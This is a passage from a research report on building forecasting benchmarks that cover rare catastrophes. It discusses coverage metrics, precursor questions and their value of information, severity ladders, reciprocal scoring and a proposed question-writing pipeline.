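Hazards that nobody listed are harder to deal with. Samotsvety put the chance of a million deaths from a hazard not on its list at 21%, almost as high as its figure for war. If the example includes this as a fifth hazard that no question covers, coverage falls from 79% to 58%. A set that covered all four named hazards would still reach only 73%.

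The questions that coders mark "other" can help extend the list. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method for the risks that companies disclose in their annual reports. One model matches each risk to a category, and another rates the match from 1 to 5. If the matches for similar risks keep getting low ratings, the list may lack a category for them. But this only finds dangers that somebody has already written about, so it would miss a hazard that is absent from both the list and the questions.

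### Token questions

Designers who know how an auditor measures coverage can raise their score without improving the question set. For example, they could write one question for each of the 12 cells, such as "Will a natural pandemic kill more than a tenth of humanity by December 31?" Plain coverage would be 100%, even though every competent forecaster would give nearly the same answer to all 12.

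Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found a milder version of this problem. They compared 40 benchmarks with ten categories of risk and concluded that counting the categories a benchmark covers often exaggerates how thoroughly it tests them. In an example from Prandi and colleagues, their model assigned 9,502 questions to the ability to process images, sound and other media, but the vast majority only described these media in words.

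Several rules would make token questions less rewarding:

- Report the number of questions in each cell, and require perhaps five before counting the cell as covered.
- Count a question as usable only if a day of research could plausibly double or halve a good forecast. FutureSearch's test, a gap of 20 percentage points between forecasters, would exclude nearly every tail question.
- Keep part of the hazard list secret until the set is finished.

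The rule about doubling or halving is the most important but also the hardest to apply consistently. The secret list would work only once or twice, because designers would soon learn what was on it.

### Where tail questions disappear

A coverage score can be low because the writers never drafted questions about catastrophes or because the filters removed them. Relative survival can distinguish these causes if the designers keep their rejected drafts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of FutureSearch's 14,073 drafts were about tail risks and 5 of those survived. Their survival rate would be 2.5%, compared with 10.8% for the other drafts, so *R* would be 0.23. About 22 would have survived at the other drafts' rate, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

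Bosse and colleagues could calculate *R* for each filter separately, because each filter rated the questions independently. They would also have to classify each draft both before and after rewriting. For example, a draft about a million deaths from measles might be rewritten as a question about 2,000 cases. The auditor should count that draft as lost even though it survived as a question, because it no longer covers the tail risk.

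A low *R* could occur because the filters reject improbable events in general or because they treat catastrophes differently. To tell these apart, the auditor can compare questions about catastrophes with questions about equally improbable but harmless events, such as an outsider winning a tennis award. If the filters remove both kinds at the same rate, the probability limits are the likely cause.

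### Is it the model or the news?

If the drafts themselves contain few tail questions, the cause could be the seeds, the instructions or the model. The comparison of human and model drafts suggested earlier can separate these causes if it changes only one at a time. People and a model would write questions from the same news articles, with the same access to web search, under two sets of instructions, one with FutureSearch's probability limits and one without. Both would then repeat the task using entries from a risk register as seeds instead of news articles.

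Coders who don't know who wrote each draft, or under which instructions, would classify them all by the rules above. The results could point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| People and the model both write few tail questions from news but many from the register | The news |
| Both write many more once the limits are gone | The instructions |
| People write more than the model under every condition | The model |
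| The model writes fewer than people only when the limits apply | The model follows the limits more strictly |

More than one of these could be true. For example, if removing the limits makes a difference only with seeds from the register, fixing the instructions alone would achieve little.

*IntelliAsk* (2026), a partial precedent, had people rate questions about scientific papers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The best human questions scored highest, and those from Qwen2.5-32B scored lowest. That model also took 55% of the words in its questions from the paper's first page. Counting how many words in forecasting questions come straight from the seed article could similarly show whether models stay closer to it than people do. But the forecasting experiment should use all the human drafts, because picking the best ones would give people an unfair advantage.

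It should also include at least ten people and several models, so that one writer's habits don't decide the result. As calculated earlier, telling a 3% share of tail questions from a 1% share takes about 770 drafts from each side if the drafts are independent. Drafts from the same article are not. With 5.6 drafts per article and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed rises by a factor of

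1 + (5.6 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.92,

to about 1,480 drafts from 264 articles. If a person needs five minutes for each short draft, that is roughly 120 hours of writing for each condition, or about 12 hours for each of ten people. Four conditions would take each person more than a week, so a first experiment might have people write only from news, with and without the limits.

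## How can a catastrophe that may never happen be turned into questions that resolve?

Nobody can wait for an engineered pandemic to find out whether a forecaster judged its probability well, so question writers can ask about earlier events that would make the pandemic more likely, about smaller disasters of the same kind, or about what other forecasters will say. The best evidence is about questions on earlier events, called precursor questions. Experts can write precursor questions that seem to be much more informative to forecasters than the popular questions on forecasting sites. There is much less evidence that language models can do the same.

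### Asking experts what would change their minds

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) looked for precursors of human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then suggested an event that could happen by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot, and estimated the probability of extinction if the event happened. By default, the interviewer repeated this for 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a series of events that each change the chance of the final one.

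The team turned these suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee worried that small groups might get the means to make an extinction-level virus. The resulting question resolves Yes if, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of experts agree that such a pathogen is possible or will be within 70 years, and at least 30% agree that it could then cost less than $5 million. Someone has to convene the panel, but the question can resolve Yes without a catastrophe.

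Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. The final comparison had 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. For each question, the superforecasters estimated the chance of a Yes and how much a Yes would change their forecast of extinction.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews scored an average of 1.22% of the highest possible value, compared with 0.12% for those from the platforms. McCaslin and colleagues describe the interview questions as nine times more informative (p = .025). The gap was similar for questions resolving later but not statistically significant (p = .10).

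The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether AI will kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and experts will then judge the world's response ineffective. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance. Such an event is both a precursor of extinction and a disaster on the scale of those on Samotsvety's list. Platform questions about AI-made films and chess scored 0.00%.

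Experts also asked about harm more often. AI harms were a topic of 25 of the 75 interview questions, or one in three, compared with one in ten in a set of 265 platform questions. Their share of all topic labels was lower, at 20% and 7%, because many questions had several labels. People wrote the platform questions, so language models aren't the only writers who neglect the subject.

The ninefold figure depends substantially on one superforecaster's rating, though. That rating accounts for most of the score of the top question for 2030, about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of voting, travel or their bank accounts. Without it, the average for 2030 would fall from 1.22% to about 0.78%, still more than six times the platforms' average. The ratings were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.03 between the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute ratings across the 2030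 questions.

The way the team selected questions also favoured the interviews. They picked most of the interview questions because they did well in the first round, but picked the platform questions for their popularity. One interview question that the team drew at random from the bottom half, about AI systems buying goods, scored lower than seven of the ten platform questions. The study therefore shows that the best interview questions beat the most popular platform questions, but it doesn't show that interviews produce better questions on average.

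It isn't always obvious whether a precursor makes the catastrophe more or less likely. A reader of the study's summary objected that a visible AI disaster might push governments to act and so lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. It added that in another project, a group with many of the same people would have become less worried after a series of escalating disasters.

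The method takes a lot of work. Rating a shortlist of 13 questions at 20 minutes each takes a forecaster more than four hours, and the experts were much less keen on rating questions than on being interviewed. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* notes that it is hard to get experts, or almost anyone, to state their beliefs as probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and giving some of the work to language models.

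### How much one answer is worth

The study's score is a version of value of information. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *c* the precursor. The value of asking about *c* is

VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)) + (1 − P(*c*)) × D(P(*U*|not *c*), P(*U*)),

where P(*U*|*c*) is the chance of the catastrophe if the precursor happens. D(*a*, *b*), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected cost in logarithmic score of forecasting *b* when *a* is right. The formula is the one used earlier for a 5% forecast when the true chance is 1%. VOI is therefore the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer about the precursor.

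Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance, and a precursor with a 5% chance would raise it to 10%. The two possible forecasts have to average out at 1%, so if the precursor doesn't happen, the chance falls to (0.01 − 0.05 × 0.10) / 0.95, or about 0.53%. D is 0.144 after a Yes and 0.0014 after a No, which gives

VOI = 0.05 × 0.144 + 0.95 × 0.0014 = 0.0085.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.056, so this precursor gets 15% of the maximum. Other precursors of the same catastrophe would score much lower:

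| Chance of the precursor | Chance of catastrophe after a Yes | After a No | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.53% | 15% |
| 30% | 2% | 0.57% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.99% | 0.8% |

An event that would make the catastrophe as likely as not scores lower than one that would only double the risk, because forecasters will almost never see the first event happen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give a similar example. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction but is extremely unlikely, while naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely change the risk. They advise question writers to look for events between these extremes.

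An unlikely precursor doesn't always score low, because the score depends mostly on the share of the total risk that comes from scenarios in which the precursor happens. That share is half in the first row of the table (0.05 × 0.10 out of 0.01) but only a twentieth in the third. The superforecaster with the extreme rating gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That event also accounted for half of the risk, and it scored 25% of the maximum. The measure therefore gives low scores to rare precursors mainly when a catastrophe could come about in many different ways, each of which adds little to the risk.

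VOI also doesn't measure what people could do with a warning. A precursor that happens once in a thousand years may be well worth watching for if governments could still prevent the disaster after seeing it.

The interviewers had already discouraged rare precursors by asking for events that were at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance, the occurrence of an event with an overall chance of 10% or more can't raise that chance above 10%, because the chance of both happening would then exceed 1%. The interviewers noted that people still tended to propose dramatic, improbable events. The team sometimes adjusted the questions to make a Yes more likely, much as FutureSearch's rewriting agent moves thresholds.

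Karger and colleagues propose another measure, the evidence ratio, that leaves out the precursor's own probability. It is the difference between the average forecasts of the catastrophe if the precursor question resolves Yes and if it resolves No, divided by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each case. A very rare precursor can score well if forecasters agree on what it would mean. A designer could choose most precursors by VOI and reserve a few places for rare ones with a high evidence ratio.

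### Can language models find the precursors?

Researchers have begun to test this directly. *CruxBench* (2026) gives models long-range questions and has them write several yes-or-no precursors, called cruxes, for each. It uses data from a forecasting platform to compare the forecast on the long-range question before and after a crux resolves. This is a more demanding test than asking people how they think they would react to a crux resolving.

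However, the platform only shows what happened on one branch. In the worked example, about 85% of the precursor's value comes from a Yes, which happens one time in 20. The other 19 times, the forecast should drop only from 1% to 0.53%, a change that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. A benchmark of this kind would need a great many rare precursors to distinguish good ones from bad ones.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instead uses prompts that focus on disagreement between forecasters. One instructs a model to list four to eight sub-questions on which the main answer depends and keep those that would divide reasonable forecasters. Another describes two well-informed forecasters who disagree about the question. Disagreement is a poor guide to precursors of tail risks, because forecasters might all agree that a theft from a high-security laboratory is 1% likely this year and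 would be very alarming. Bosse and colleagues also apply their "high entropy" test to the sub-questions their agents use in forecasting.

In a small experiment at Manifest, a 2023 forecasting conference, raters found precursor questions from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative than ones written by people. Today's models can probably do better. But if the prompt or the score favours uncertain and disputed precursors, even an excellent result would be weak evidence of how well a model writes questions about rare ones.

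### Smaller disasters and wider nets

A severity ladder is a set of questions about the same kind of event at rising thresholds, such as 10, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. Questions at the lower thresholds resolve Yes often enough to test a forecaster. McCaslin and colleagues' set includes a partial ladder, with questions about AI causing at least 100 deaths, at least 1,000 and more than a million. But these questions come from different interviews and have different deadlines and extra conditions, so the answers aren't directly comparable.

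Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a laboratory accident will kill at least 10 people within five years, a 2% chance that one will kill at least 1,000 and a 0.4% chance that one will kill at least 100,000. For a 95% chance that at least one question resolves Yes, it takes about 30 independent questions at 10% each, 150 at 2% or 750 at 0.4%. If the probability keeps falling fivefold with each hundredfold rise in deaths, the chance of at least 10 million deaths is 0.08%.

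But the pattern may not continue. A leak that infects a few technicians and the release of a virus designed to spread have different causes, and someone who forecasts the first well may know nothing about the second. Using a ladder means testing forecasters on the lower rungs and assuming that their skill carries over to the top. It does allow one immediate check, since a forecaster who gives at least 100,000 deaths a higher probability than at least 1,000 has made a mistake whatever happens.

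Pooling many places or hazards into one question raises the probability without lowering the severity. If each of 50 countries has an independent 0.2% chance of reporting the theft of a dangerous pathogen, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.5%, which is above FutureSearch's 5% floor.

The weakness of pooling is that very different beliefs can lead to the same forecast. Someone who gives one country a 5% chance and the other 49 a 0.1% chance each also arrives at 9.5%. The two forecasters will get the same score, though only one of them could say which country to inspect first. Pooling hazards can also hide the rarer ones. By Samotsvety's figures, a question about a million deaths from either a natural pandemic or biological weapons would have about a 24% chance of resolving yes, and the chance from natural pandemics alone is 22%.

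People also make mistakes with pooled questions. Karger and colleagues warn that forecasters sometimes give war anywhere in the world a lower probability than war in a particular region, even though the first includes the second. An evaluator can catch this by asking both the pooled question and some of the narrower questions it covers.

### Conditional and open-ended questions

A conditional question asks whether the catastrophe will happen if something else happens first. For example, if a government confirms by June that somebody has released an engineered pathogen, will the pathogen kill at least 100,000 people within a year? The answer might be 10% or 20%, which is within the range that designers prefer. But if no government confirms a release by June, the question is annulled. If each condition is 5% likely, a designer would need about 2,000 questions to get 100 that resolve.

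A pair of conditional questions can also mislead anyone who wants to know whether a policy works. Karger and colleagues use the example of a carbon tax that governments adopt only once Florida is under water. Forecasters might correctly expect terrible outcomes if the tax is adopted, even though the tax wouldn't cause them. Stricter laboratory rules could look dangerous in the same way if governments tend to pass them after accidents. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately. This removes the confusion, but nobody can ever resolve the question.

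Even skilled forecasters find conditional probabilities hard. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, their overall probability of extinction must be at least 5%, so an estimate of 1% would be inconsistent. McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey software asked them to revise their answers.

Working through scenarios may also change what people believe. Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the chance of extinction under all 16 combinations of four precursors. Their average overall probability was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey months earlier. Two people raised their estimates about fourfold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether recent events or the exercise had persuaded them.

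Unlike all of these designs, open-ended questions don't require the question writer to think of the danger first, which is one reason *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* gives for using them. For example, the answer to "What will cause the next disaster that kills 100,000 people?" could be an engineered virus even if the writer had never heard of one.

The scoring rule in that paper works against this, however. A forecaster gives one answer and a probability *q* that it is right, and scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is and −*q*² if it isn't. If *q* is honest, the expected score is

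*q*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*².

Naming a cause with a 30% chance scores 0.09 on average, and naming one with a 3% chance scores 0.0009. Forecasters therefore do best by always naming the most likely cause and leaving out less likely ones, such as an engineered virus. Letting them list several answers, each with a probability, would fix this. A designer would also have to accept "none" as an answer and ask the question in advance, which OpenForesight doesn't do.

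### Scores that don't need an outcome

Reciprocal scoring allows forecasts to be scored without waiting for the outcome. Karger and colleagues propose dividing proven forecasters at random into separate teams and having each team predict the other's median forecast. A team could learn within days how well it had predicted the other team's 25-year forecast of engineered pandemics. If each team believes the other is trying to forecast accurately, its best strategy is to do the same. Karger and colleagues report that in earlier work, forecasts made this way were often as accurate as ordinary ones. That evidence comes from questions with known outcomes, so it can't show that the method works for events decades away.

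The paper acknowledges that two teams can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a misconception. They could also collude or settle on an obvious, lazy answer, so the organisers need rules to prevent that. Shared misconceptions are a greater danger with language models, because two teams of models that both overestimate rare events could predict each other's answers very well even if their estimates were far too high. The method is safer with experienced human forecasters, and a benchmark could use their median forecast as a temporary answer until the real one is known.

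In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) separate imagining a catastrophe from judging its probability. One group writes detailed scenarios of disasters caused by AI. A second group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates the likelihood and cost of each. The groups then repeat the process, and each learns from the other's work. *Dark Speculation* argues that the groups should stay independent, which seems sensible because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to overestimate its probability.

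Their model comes from insurance. The total loss by time *t* is the sum of the losses from each event so far,

X(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*),

where N(*t*) is the number of events and each *Z* is the size of one loss. Underwriters can't estimate either the frequency or the size of an event that nobody has thought of, so the scenario writers have to come first.

American insurers already do the easier half of this, which is estimating losses. A government terrorism insurance programme described a car bomb spreading radioactive material in Atlanta, down to the street corner and the wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses, but not how likely the attack was. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal is theoretical, and no outcome would show whether the underwriters' probabilities were right. Every added detail also makes a scenario less probable. The scenarios are probably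 most useful to question writers as starting points, since a detailed one contains many events before the catastrophe that they can ask about.

### Putting the designs into a pipeline

A system like FutureSearch's could adopt most of these ideas without new technology, though nobody seems to have tested them together. First, the drafting agent would get seeds from a hazard list and from scenarios like those Carpenter and colleagues describe, as well as from news articles. For each catastrophe, it would write a question about the event itself, a severity ladder and questions about several precursors.

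The second change is a reserved quota. Suppose a designer sets aside 150 of 1,500 places and exempts them from the 5% floor and from the rule that good forecasters should differ by 20 percentage points. The ambiguity and resolvability filters would still apply. One possible mix is:

| Reserved questions | Number | Typical chance of a Yes | Expected Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |
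| Middle rungs of ladders | 40 | 1% | 0.4 |
| The catastrophes themselves | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The designer should expect about five Yes answers per round, nearly all to questions about precursors. That is too few to rank forecasters, but ten rounds would produce about 50. Simulated worlds, where questions about rare events resolve immediately, could supply more evidence in the meantime. Scores on the reserved questions need their own column because they would hardly affect the overall average. Precursors that may go unnoticed, such as an unreported theft, need especially careful resolution.

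The third change is to filter for importance. Hillebrandt's priority filter has an agent give each question six scores from 0 to 100 and combines them:

priority = 0.25 × importance + 0.25 × neglectedness + 0.20 × tractability + 0.10 × (soon + sudden + sharp).

Importance means the answer could change policy or spending, and "sharp" means the event might come without clear warning. A question needs a total of at least 60 to pass, and at most three questions on the same topic can go forward.

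Suppose the question about an engineered pandemic gets 95 for importance, 80 for neglectedness, 30 for tractability, 20 for soon, 90 for sudden and 80 for sharp. Its total is 69, so it passes despite being hard to forecast. A question about a minor policy deadline might get 40, 40, 90, 90, 50 and 20, for a total of 54, and fail. (Both sets of scores are invented.)

In Hillebrandt's system, the pandemic question might never reach the priority filter, because the quality filter before it favours uncertain outcomes and, by default, keeps only the top five questions. Running the priority filter first would give important but improbable questions a better chance of being kept. A later check treats tail risks better, because it flags forecasts below 2% or above 98% without rejecting them. A designer should also drop "sharp" as a criterion for choosing precursors, because it favours events that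 come without warning, and precursors are useful only if they provide warning.

### Questions that reveal too much

Some precursor questions could help someone cause the catastrophe. A model that lists the most informative steps towards an engineered pandemic may also be listing the obstacles a terrorist would need to overcome. Karger and colleagues say it would be "reckless" to hold a contest in which experts predict which pathogens would do the most damage after gene editing. They oppose banning all research that someone could conceivably misuse, but they also oppose having no restrictions. They would slow down when leading scientists raise the alarm, which they say was happening with engineered pandemics in 2022.

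Automation makes this harder because a pipeline that produces thousands of drafts also produces thousands of rejected ones, and Hillebrandt's reports include the early rejects to show readers what the system considered. A biosecurity specialist should review drafts about biological hazards before anyone outside the team sees them. Writers can also ask about deaths, official findings and new safety rules instead of techniques. A question about how many people an outbreak will kill reveals much less than one about which laboratory method will work first.
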